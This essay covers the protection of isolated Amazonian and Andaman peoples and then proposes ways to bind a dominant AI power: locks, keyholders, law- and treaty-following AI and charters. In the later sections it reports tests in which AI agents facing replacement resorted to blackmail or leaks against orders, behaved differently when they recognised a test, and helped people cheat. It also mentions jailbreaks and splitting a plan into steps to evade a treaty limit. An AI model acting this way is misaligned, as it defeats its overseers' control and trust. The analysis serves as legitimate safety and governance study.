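For most of the twentieth century, Brazil tried to integrate isolated peoples. Government teams hung knives and pans along forest trails, set up camp nearby and waited. In 1981 Sydney Possuelo led one of the best-equipped of these missions, to the Arara people, with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter. He had resolved that nobody would die, but people died of disease. In 1987 a meeting of specialists, many of whom had made such contacts, concluded that their teams were the "spearhead" of a society invading these peoples' land. FUNAI then stopped seeking contact and left the decision to the isolated groups. Possuelo set up the department that carried out the new policy.

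FUNAI first establishes whether an isolated people lives in an area. When neighbours or forest workers report a sighting, field teams look for footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens, hunting trails and traps, without approaching the people who made them. If the evidence is good enough, the agency can issue a temporary order that keeps outsiders off the land while it investigates further. The government may later mark out a permanent territory. It did this in 1998 for Massaco, the first territory Brazil fully recognised solely for an isolated people, although no outsider had yet seen its inhabitants. Agents guard such areas with posts, patrols and overflights. One agent, José Carlos Meirelles, said in 2010 that the population he had monitored for 20 years had grown.

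The policy's weak points are political. A temporary order lapses unless the government renews it, and 36 of the 124 groups live on land with no protected status. During Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, officials suppressed evidence of isolated people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could have the land. Bruno Pereira, who had coordinated FUNAI's work on isolated peoples, left the government in those years and continued working with Indigenous patrols in the Javari Valley. Poachers shot and killed him and the journalist Dom Phillips there in 2022.

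Indigenous neighbours often guard isolated peoples' land when the state neglects to. In the Arariboia territory, the Guajajara Guardians have shut 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they started, partly to protect isolated Awá who share the forest. Attackers have killed six of the Guardians.

Brazil has made exceptions to its no-contact policy for very small groups. It tried to contact the last survivor of a people in Rondônia, often called the Tanaru man. He refused, and in 2005 he wounded a member of a government team with an arrow. Agents then respected his wish to be left alone and guarded about 8,000 hectares of forest around him until he died in 2022.

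### Peru's reserves

Peru has protected isolated peoples by law since 2006. The state must recognise that a people exists and then create a reserve, which settlers and companies may not enter. But the law allows the state to exploit resources inside a reserve if it declares this a public necessity. Conrad Feather of the Forest Peoples Programme, a campaigning organisation, wrote in *Isolated tribes* (2015) that the government had opened about a third of one reserve, set up for the Nahua (also called the Yora) and others, to gas extraction. According to the Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, three wells were already operating when the government approved 21 more in January 2014.

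Disputes over protecting isolated peoples' land often start with whether anyone lives there. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, said that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the figure of the isolated Amazonian. In 2023 Indigenous organisations and their allies stopped a bill that would have opened the reserves to industry. But in September 2025 a government commission rejected the proposed Yavarí Mirim reserve, which Indigenous organisations had sought for more than 20 years. Isolated peoples depend on others to prove to such commissions that they exist, and oil and logging companies have an interest in disputing the evidence.

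### What contact has done

The best statistics on deaths from contact are in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015). It compiles records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics. On average, an epidemic killed 25% of the population within a year, and the worst killed 97%.

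Total losses were often much higher because epidemics recurred, about seven years apart on average and closer together soon after contact. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the population would leave only 18% of the original number, not counting births. The table combines figures from *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil in Facing the Covid-19 Pandemic* for the Nambikwara and Asurini, from Survival International for the Suruí Paiter, and from Walker and colleagues for the Aché.

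| People | Period | Share who died or population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nambikwara, Brazil | 1948–1956 | 90% |
| Asurini, Brazil | 1953–1962 | 81.5% |
| Suruí Paiter, Brazil | 1980–1986 | About 75% |
| Northern Aché band, Paraguay | From 1978 | 1 person of 25 |
| Puerto Barra Aché, Paraguay | From 1979 | None of 35 |

In the two Aché cases, missionaries or anthropologists gave antibiotics and food on the spot. The people who contacted the Puerto Barra Aché have cared for them ever since. But in Peru, missionaries looked after the Yora for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. The same thing had happened at another Aché community in 1975.

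Death rates after contact have fallen. Walker and colleagues estimate that a contact in 1963 would have led to an annual death rate of 24%, and a similar contact in 2015 to one of 10%. The estimate for recent years is shaky because their data include only four epidemics since 2000, two of them outbreaks of hepatitis, which kills few people. Even 10% would mean five deaths a year among 50 Sentinelese. The neighbouring Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised the Andaman Islands in the 1850s, and about 50 remain.

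### The case for controlled contact

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in an editorial in *Science* that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples instead of leaving them alone. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, doctors and cultural translators would bring food and supplies and stay for at least a year. Critics have attacked all of the argument's premises.

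Walker and Hill doubt that isolated groups can last. In a 2016 study, Walker, Kesler and Hill used satellite images to measure the clearings that eight groups had made for villages and gardens over 10 to 14 years. Assuming roughly nine people per hectare, they estimated that one group had about 400 members and was clearly growing. The others had fewer than 120 each and showed no sizeable growth, so the researchers classed them as critically endangered. Cleared land is an imperfect measure of population because, as they acknowledge, a group that gives up farming to keep moving will seem to shrink. Walker and Hill have also argued that newly contacted groups of only about 50 can recover, so small size alone does not doom a people, though it is much more dangerous when they also face loggers and gunmen.

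Walker and Hill think contact is inevitable and that planned contact is better than accidental contact. In 2014 about 40 Txapanawa walked out of the forest in Brazil, probably after drug traffickers had driven them from Peru. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) reports that such cases made officials in Brazil and Peru reconsider their policies. Possuelo calls it "ridiculous" to treat contact as inevitable. Feather agrees with Walker and Hill that most of these peoples have little chance without far better protection, but concludes that governments should provide that protection.

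The medical premise is that good care can keep deaths close to zero. The Aché cases support it, and the Arara case counts against it. A simple comparison shows how much depends on the quality of care. Let *m*<sub>p</sub> be the share of people who would die after a planned contact, *m*<sub>a</sub> the share who would die after an accidental one, and *q* the chance that an accidental one will happen if nobody intervenes. Planned contact saves lives on average only if

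*m*<sub>p</sub> < *q* × *m*<sub>a</sub>

If accidental contact would kill 25% of a group and planned contact would kill 2%, planned contact saves lives on average when the chance of an accident is above 8%. If planned contact would kill 10%, the chance of an accident must be above 40%. If the doctors leave early and 30% die, planned contact is worse than even a certain accident. Guarding the land better makes an accident less likely, so it makes planned contact harder to justify.

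Walker and Hill accept much of this. They recommend contact only for groups that are not growing, and only if it is well organised. Critics doubt that it would be. Forest Peoples Programme expects oil companies, loggers and missionaries to take over any contact programme for their own ends. A government that will not pay for guard posts is also unlikely to pay for doctors to live in the forest for decades. The states best able to make contact safely are therefore usually the ones that could keep intruders out instead. However, guarding the border comes too late for a group that is already very small or infected.

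Walker and Hill believe that most isolated people would like contact if they weren't afraid. In their interviews after contact, people unanimously said that fear of death or slavery had kept them away and that they wanted steel tools and trade. But fear of being killed is a good reason to refuse contact, and researchers can interview only people who have come out and survived. One of those survivors, Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, said he would tell the Awá still in the forest to stay there. Survival International chose to publish his words, just as Walker and Hill chose what to report, but one such case is enough to disprove unanimity.

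The defenders of no contact mainly argue that isolated peoples should decide for themselves. Feather holds that the choice is theirs even if they choose badly, and a platform of Peruvian Indigenous federations called the proposal arrogant. Walker and Hill would also respect a refusal. But a team has to come close to ask, and by then it may already have passed on a virus.

### The Tagaeri and Taromenane case

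In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on the rights of peoples in voluntary isolation, in a case concerning the Tagaeri and Taromenane of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The court's *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) summarises the case.

In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for isolated peoples in which it permanently banned oil drilling and other extraction. It did not fix the boundaries until 2007, when it added a buffer ten kilometres wide. Oil wells surrounded the zone. The company running the Armadillo oilfield argued that it should be free to work there because the field lay outside the zone and the buffer, although there was evidence that isolated people used the area. Attackers, including members of other Indigenous peoples, killed isolated people in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the 2013 attack, Waorani men took revenge for the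 killing of an elderly couple and carried off two sisters aged about six and two.

The Court accepted that a closed zone with a buffer can protect a people's land. It found Ecuador responsible for drawing the boundary carelessly and failing to keep intruders out. The Court also wanted a way to enlarge the zone if the people moved. It held Ecuador responsible for the deaths in 2013, even though no state agent took part, because officials knew an attack was imminent and did not do enough to prevent it. It also condemned Ecuador's treatment of the girls. Officials had let the attackers' community keep them at first, allowed others to separate them, and made decisions about their lives without asking them. Three of the seven judges dissented at least in part.

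The judgment makes non-contact the starting point for assessing anything a state does near such peoples. *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle in the Tagaeri and Taromenane* (Auz, 2025) examines the judgment's use of the precautionary principle, under which a state should guard against a grave danger before the evidence is conclusive. Without that principle, a company could keep drilling at a place like Armadillo until someone proved that isolated people lived there, and obtaining that proof might involve contact with them.

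The Court ordered Ecuador to expand the protected area and monitor it better, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025), but the Court has no police to enforce the order. Progress had been slow even before the judgment. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to leave the oil in Block 43, a large oil block, in the ground. The government began closing the block's nearly 250 wells in August 2024 and said the work would last until about 2029. In July 2025, four months after the judgment, the government merged its environment ministry into the ministry for energy and mines.

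### Consent from people nobody can ask

International law requires a people's consent before anyone carries out a project on its land, but an isolated people cannot be asked. As the Environmental Defense Fund explains, the Court therefore requires states to treat a people's decision to stay isolated as an explicit rejection of any policy that might force contact on it.

In other cases, a people's behaviour is harder to interpret. An American missionary, Karen Duffy, left gifts for the Taromenane and interpreted the spears they left as a sign of thanks. Penti Baihua, a leader of the closely related Waorani, replied that his people never left spears as an invitation when they lived in isolation. On North Sentinel, islanders accepted coconuts in 1991 and shot Chau with arrows in 2018. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in official visits between 1986 and 2004, saw no unfriendliness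 during them and now favours strictly regulated meetings, partly to warn the islanders about intruders. People who shoot at a visitor may want him to leave without refusing all later contact. SAPIENS's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* argues that nobody can know what a people wants merely from how it treats trespassers.

Even with that uncertainty, leaving people alone is safer. Contact made in the mistaken belief that a people wants it may kill many of them within weeks, whereas a people wrongly assumed to want isolation can correct the mistake by walking out, as the Txapanawa did. But leaving them alone is also a serious mistake if they are dying of something a doctor could treat and don't know that doctors exist.

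### What a dominant AI power could fix

A dominant AI power could prevent most enforcement failures. Its drones could turn back every boat near North Sentinel and find a logging road on the day work began. Nobody could bribe its guards or frighten them off, and they would cost so little relative to its wealth that it would have no reason to cut their budget. Sterilised machines could patrol without introducing diseases such as measles.

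The dominant power could still change its policy, and far fewer people could do anything about it. In Indonesia, the German company BASF withdrew from a $2.6 billion nickel-processing project on the land of the isolated Hongana Manyawa after campaigners sent more than 20,000 protest emails. BASF has customers and a reputation to protect. A power that needed neither could redraw the boundaries as easily as the Chief Commissioner can, and no foreign court could hold it responsible.

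The dominant power might become much better at learning what isolated people want. With hidden microphones, it could probably learn the Sentinelese language and hear what the islanders say about outsiders. This would be better evidence than guesses about what they mean when they shoot arrows, but gathering it would require constant secret surveillance that the islanders had never accepted. The power would also be the only judge of what it had heard, whereas today anthropologists, campaigners and Indigenous neighbours can at least dispute an official's interpretation.

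The same technology might let it vaccinate the islanders without their noticing. This is easier to defend than Walzer's imagined chemical for turning Algerians into Swedes, because a vaccine leaves people's beliefs and customs alone. But the islanders would still know nothing about a decision affecting their bodies, and they would have no way to object to the next one.

The islanders probably don't know that a 1956 regulation protects them, and may well believe that their arrows keep the boats away. They therefore can't protest if an official changes the regulation, and the first sign that the patrols had stopped would be strangers landing. Survival International describes isolation as a continuing choice by people who know that outsiders exist, and perfect enforcement could eventually remove that choice. If no boat came near for a hundred years, the islanders' descendants might stop believing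 in outsiders.

The religious settlement could avoid this problem because it can tell the power what it wants and read its own charter, but it would have to keep those abilities. Even if it asked for complete isolation, it would need some members in each generation to deal regularly with the outside world, so that someone could report a breach or ask to change the terms.

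## Ways to bind a power that has no rival

A dominant power could keep every boat away from an isolated island for a century and then change its policy in an afternoon. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would prevent such a change or make it difficult. Most have never been put into practice, and most were designed for rival states, so a small community would have to adapt them.

### AI systems that can't attack, or won't

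The most ambitious way to bind such a power is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the power to break its promise later. Patell and Guest describe two versions for a country that might gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. It could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their operator orders them to.

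Removing abilities from AI systems takes deliberate work, because they tend to appear as the systems become generally more capable. One proposal would build the limits into the chips that run the systems, but its designers think the technology could take several years to develop. The limits would also have to cover indirect uses. A system that can't design weapons might still invent a new material or engine that someone else uses to make a weapon. A ban broad enough to prevent this could block a lot of useful science.

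Training an AI system to refuse some requests keeps its useful abilities intact, but developers can't yet make refusal reliable. Users have often got AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo that training cheaply, and a dominant power would have the weights of its own systems.

Outsiders would find either version hard to verify. They would need to know that the systems they can see have the promised limits and that no other powerful systems exist. Ruling out a secret data centre might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country.

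AI systems also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system refuses to help unless its successor will have the same guarantee. If the guarantee has a 99% chance of passing intact to each new generation, it has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 generations and a 37% chance of lasting 100. Patell and Guest also warn that such a rule would prevent developers from correcting a system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

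### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest sketch three other devices that they consider more speculative. In an *escrow*, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. But the owner can break the promise once it has everything back. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

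The deposit would have to matter to a country that AI had made vastly richer. One idea is to deposit things that AI can't make more of, such as historical treasures. An aggressive state might take its deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, before the host could destroy the deposit. A dominant power could attack any possible host, and the host would have to risk ruin to protect 3,000 farmers.

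*Active shields*, an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, are defensive weapons that would stay locked unless their sensors detected an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, but these restrain rogue officers, not the state itself. Shields would reassure others only if they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, if outsiders could confirm that the locks were real, and if nobody could fool the sensors. A state that wanted to start a war might fake an attack on itself to unlock them.

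A simpler lock would disable a weapon inside a fixed area. It would only have to detect the weapon's location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. This suits the religious settlement well, since the settlers mainly need the power's machines to stay out of the valley.

*Automatic degradation* would damage the power's assets if the power broke its promise. For instance, a switch might cut the electricity to its military data centres if sensors detected a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the automatic penalty still depended on governments to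 carry it out.

A switch wired into a data centre could shut it down without their cooperation, but a false alarm could then be disastrous. Choosing the size of the penalty is especially hard when protecting small communities. No state would agree to lose its military data centres because one digger had strayed into a farmer's field. It might agree to a small penalty, but a dominant power could accept that penalty and take the field anyway.

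### AI that obeys laws or treaties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles should obey their employers only within the law. It calls agents that are loyal but would break the law "AI henchmen", and argues that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people. Suing the government after an agent breaks the law is a weak safeguard, because legal immunities often protect states and their officials.

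Current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier scholars had assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

Law-following agents would replace one of the protections that automation removes, the soldier or official who refuses an illegal order. But they would protect a community only as well as the law did. They would have opened the Kiowa reservation to settlers, because Congress had approved the sale. They would be more useful in a place like Åland, where the law requires the islanders' consent to any change in their autonomy.

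In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) extend the idea to agreements between states. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty clauses that its plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance exceeded an agreed limit.

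A power could get around such a limit by dividing its plan into small steps. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the power orders 20 steps that each have an independent 4% chance of breaching the treaty. The agent would accept every step, although the chance of at least one breach is 56%. The treaty should therefore limit the risk of the whole plan. It should also cover every agent the state runs, because otherwise one ministry could pass a forbidden job to another ministry's agents.

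Checking an agent's written reasoning wouldn't reliably show why it reached its conclusion. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which AI models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but searched the general literature instead of following it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

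Even perfectly obedient agents would not help the settlement if the states that signed the treaty could amend it together. The treaty would have to name the settlement and require its consent to any change in its protection.

### What AI companies' constitutions say about power

Some published model specifications already address concentrated power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, which says Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says one reason the company has a specification is that it doesn't want the benefits or control of AI to end up "in the hands of a few". *Open Problems With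 Claude's Constitution* interprets the kind of safety Anthropic wants from Claude as, roughly, getting through the arrival of much more advanced AI with pluralism intact.

Rules like these might help prevent a dominant power from emerging, but they would do less for communities living under one. A country that outgrew the rest of the world through trade, or an AI that voters had put in charge, might not have gained its power illegitimately. A rule against seizing power also doesn't settle whether an AI system may dig up a valley for a government that already has power.

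According to Lawfare, a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do that. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, states its demand in the title *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. But *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is "at best a second draft" and will need changes. That is good advice for a new document, but a community can't rely on a clause that a company may still need to rewrite.

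### How reliable trained values are

A well-drafted constitution also has to shape what the AI does. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of training but acknowledges Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and in the company's own use.

Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which AI agents faced replacement by a newer version, or learned that their company had dropped the goal it first gave them. Agents built on a range of leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. The dominant power could create a similar conflict by telling its agents to respect a protected valley's boundary and also to build a data centre as fast as possible. Practice cases couldn't rule out a breach, because an agent that recognised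 a test might respect the boundary only while the test lasted.

In other experiments they cite, AI agents complied with requests to cheat on someone's behalf much more often than humans did, and people found ways to get the agents to cheat without saying exactly what they wanted. An official who wanted the valley might likewise set a target that the agents could meet only by taking the land, without ever ordering anyone to seize it.

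### Institutions that could last for millions of years

If developers learn to make AI values reliable, a guarantee could last much longer than any past constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an AI-based institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the world's main powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later generations want different things, whereas an AI system can keep an exact copy of its original values.

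Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant power could do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to consult that system when the meaning is unclear. The machines also stop anyone from building others that don't obey.
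3. It stores copies of the system in many places.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The fourth step would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant. It would also stop small errors from accumulating over many generations, because it would compare each new system with the original as well as with the one before it. But the original might not understand a far more capable successor, or notice that the successor was deceiving it.

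Copies can make accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and each check restores the version that most copies share. A corrupted version can replace the correct one only if at least three copies become corrupted between the same two checks, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, the chance is about one in two billion. Copying doesn't protect against mistakes in the original, though, because every copy contains them.

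A guarantee strong enough to last is therefore a form of lock-in. If its drafters define a community as a group of biological humans, the experimenters' digital people might have no protection for a million years. If they give the settlement's council full control of the valley, a cruel council many centuries later will have it too. The machinery that enforces the charter could also enforce anything else the dominant power wanted to make permanent.

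Temporary arrangements can become permanent. Forethought describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. A power that set up systems to protect communities during a dangerous decade might use the same systems to stay in charge afterward.

One way to reduce the problem is to fix as little as possible. An *interim charter* would come up for review every 30 years or so, and the power and the community could change any part of it by agreement. If the charter lapses when they don't agree, the power can end it just by refusing to renew it. If the old terms continue instead, the power can't do that, but either side can keep a bad clause that suits it by refusing to change it. The community is safer if the old terms continue.

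The only thing this arrangement locks in is that nobody can reduce the community's protection without its consent. But the power might be able to manufacture that consent by moving newcomers into the valley or using AI to persuade the residents. Forethought adds that future rulers may be able to design people who endorse them. A charter could guard against all this by fixing who counts as a member and how outsiders may approach them, but its drafters would then have to write rules that would stay right for a very long time.

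The charter also needs someone to interpret it. If the original AI system decides every case, it may apply the founders' understanding to situations they never imagined. But allowing later systems to reinterpret the text might gradually narrow "interference" to mean only armed invasion. Requiring the community's consent to any new reading that narrows its protection would prevent this, while leaving both sides free to update the rest.

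### Deals made before anyone has won

Some safeguards don't depend on one AI system having the right values. One is an early agreement between possible winners, which Fin Moorhouse, posting as finm, compares to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. Similarly, the United States and China might both prefer a promise to share power while neither knows who will come out ahead. Once one has clearly won, it has no reason to make that deal.

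The same reasoning can be applied to autonomy. Suppose two states might each become dominant, and they consider a rule that the winner must leave communities on the losing side to govern themselves. The rule would be worth *v* to the loser and would take *c* from the winner. A state that has a chance *p* of winning gains from the rule, on average, if

(1 − *p*)*v* > *pc*, or *v*/*c* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

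| State's chance of winning | How many times larger *v* must be than *c* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 100% | No value is enough |

If sparing a few valleys takes only a tiny share of the winner's resources, *v* might be thousands of times larger than *c*. Even a state that was 99.9% sure of winning could then gain from the rule. The opportunity might last until the result was almost certain, but a state with a small lead might wrongly believe it had already won.

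The settlement can't win the race, so it has nothing to offer in these negotiations. It would benefit only if the states wrote the rule to cover every small community, not just their own citizens. They might do so because neither could be sure which of its people would become a minority under the other.

finm worries that people could commit themselves to hugely important terms before they are wise enough to choose them. The suggested safeguards include a cap on how much anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying on the forum, suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. Both ideas would be risky for a community if the winner chose the interpreters, or could declare the agreement misconceived.

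An early deal also needs enforcement, because once *p* reaches 100%, the winner would do better by breaking the rule unless something stops it. The best use of the time before then may be to install locks and other devices while both sides still have engineers who can inspect them and enough power to insist on inspections.

### Several keyholders

A power could also divide control so that its machines may enter a community only if several separate bodies agree. Suppose there are *n* keyholders, and each has an independent chance *q* of agreeing to a wrongful entry. The chance that they all agree is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. But one cause, such as a coup or a shared AI adviser, might sway them all. If the chance of that is *s*, the total becomes

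*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses *q* = 10%.

| Keyholders | Chance of wrongful entry if they are fully independent | The same, with a 1% chance that one cause sways them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Once there are three keyholders, making them independent of one another helps much more than adding others. No single official should be able to appoint or dismiss all of them, and they should use AI advisers from different developers. At least one keyholder should have its own reason to protect the community, as the community's council does.

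Vetoes can also block justified entry. If five keyholders decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to rescue a child who will die without a transfusion, the chance that they all agree is only 59%. Emergencies therefore need a separate procedure, with independent judges and a short list of permitted grounds. That procedure would be the easiest way in for a power with bad intentions, so it should admit only a medical team or a few inspectors, and only for a fixed time.

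### A guardian with one job

A community might instead ask for an AI system that does only one thing, such as keeping the power's machines out of the valley. Such a guardian wouldn't need sound views about ethics or politics. Its designers could make it fairly simple, test it thoroughly and prevent it from learning anything new, so that its goals wouldn't drift.

But giving a system one goal doesn't limit how it pursues that goal. A very capable guardian might destroy a distant factory because the factory could one day build diggers. It might also stop settlers from leaving, in case they came back with intruders. Its designers would also have to restrict its powers, perhaps to sounding an alarm and sending a signal to stop machines.

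A guardian strong enough to defeat the dominant power's forces would itself be the dominant power, and the settlers would depend on its goodwill instead. A weaker guardian could protect them only if the power's machines obeyed the guardian's signal to stop, and the power could build machines that ignored the signal.

### Weapons and distance

The settlers could try to defend the valley themselves. Forethought considers it possible that future technology will strongly favour defenders, so that even weak groups can hold their territory. But a valley would be hard to defend, because the power would control the river upstream and the air overhead. Weapons that could deter such a power would also endanger the neighbours and give the power a real reason to intervene.

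The experimenters could make seizure less attractive by having their computers erase themselves if anyone tried to take them. But if those computers were running digital people, erasing them would kill the people the experimenters wanted to protect. Farmers have no similar option, since they can't erase their land.

Distance might protect a small community better than weapons. Forethought suggests that whole star systems could be very easy to defend, so whoever settled one first might keep it indefinitely. Launching small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies within reach, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. A dominant power could easily spare the energy to send a community to a distant star.

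The same calculation implies that the power could also claim nearly every star system soon after an intelligence explosion, so the community would need to claim its share before then or receive it as a gift. A gift might include a ship and computers that the power had built, which could contain hidden instructions. Distance wouldn't give the community much warning of an attack either. From ten light years away, a weapon travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch.

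Moving to another star would suit some experimenters, but it would put any minds they mistreated out of reach of rescue. It would make little sense as protection for the settlers, who want a guarantee because they want to stay in the valley.

### A fence around the valley

For the settlement, the best combination would probably start with an agreement between rival powers while each still had some leverage. The agreement would name every protected community. Both sides would build a location lock into all machines that could seriously harm a community, including diggers and construction robots as well as weapons. The locks would keep the machines out of the valley and the airspace above it. They would check their position against the landscape and the stars as well as satellite signals, because a dominant power could fake the signals. The agreement would also limit pollution and how much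 water anyone could take from the river upstream.

The settlement's council would hold one of the five keys required to open the locks. Independent judges could admit a small team in an emergency. The charter would come up for review every 30 years, and the old terms would continue if the two sides disagreed.

The settlers refuse to use AI, so they couldn't inspect the locks themselves. Engineers from the political enclave could do it, and they would have reason to be careful because the same locks would protect the enclave. The power could also send a digger to the boundary once a month so the settlers could watch it stop. This would show only that one digger's lock worked that day, but anyone in the valley could understand the result.

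Suppose one rival becomes dominant, and 80 years later its new leaders want the valley for a data centre. They order the diggers in, but the locks stop the machines. Repealing the law that protects the settlement doesn't help them, because the locks don't depend on it. Four of the keyholders give in, but the council still refuses, and the judges find no emergency. So far the guarantee has survived a change of leaders, the repeal of the law and the loss of most of its human defenders.

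The leaders then have a factory build a few dozen diggers without locks. This could be prevented only if no factory would build such a machine and no AI system would design one, then or later. One workshop that the inspectors didn't know about would be enough to build them. The enclave's engineers might discover it in time to warn the settlers, but neither community could stop the diggers.
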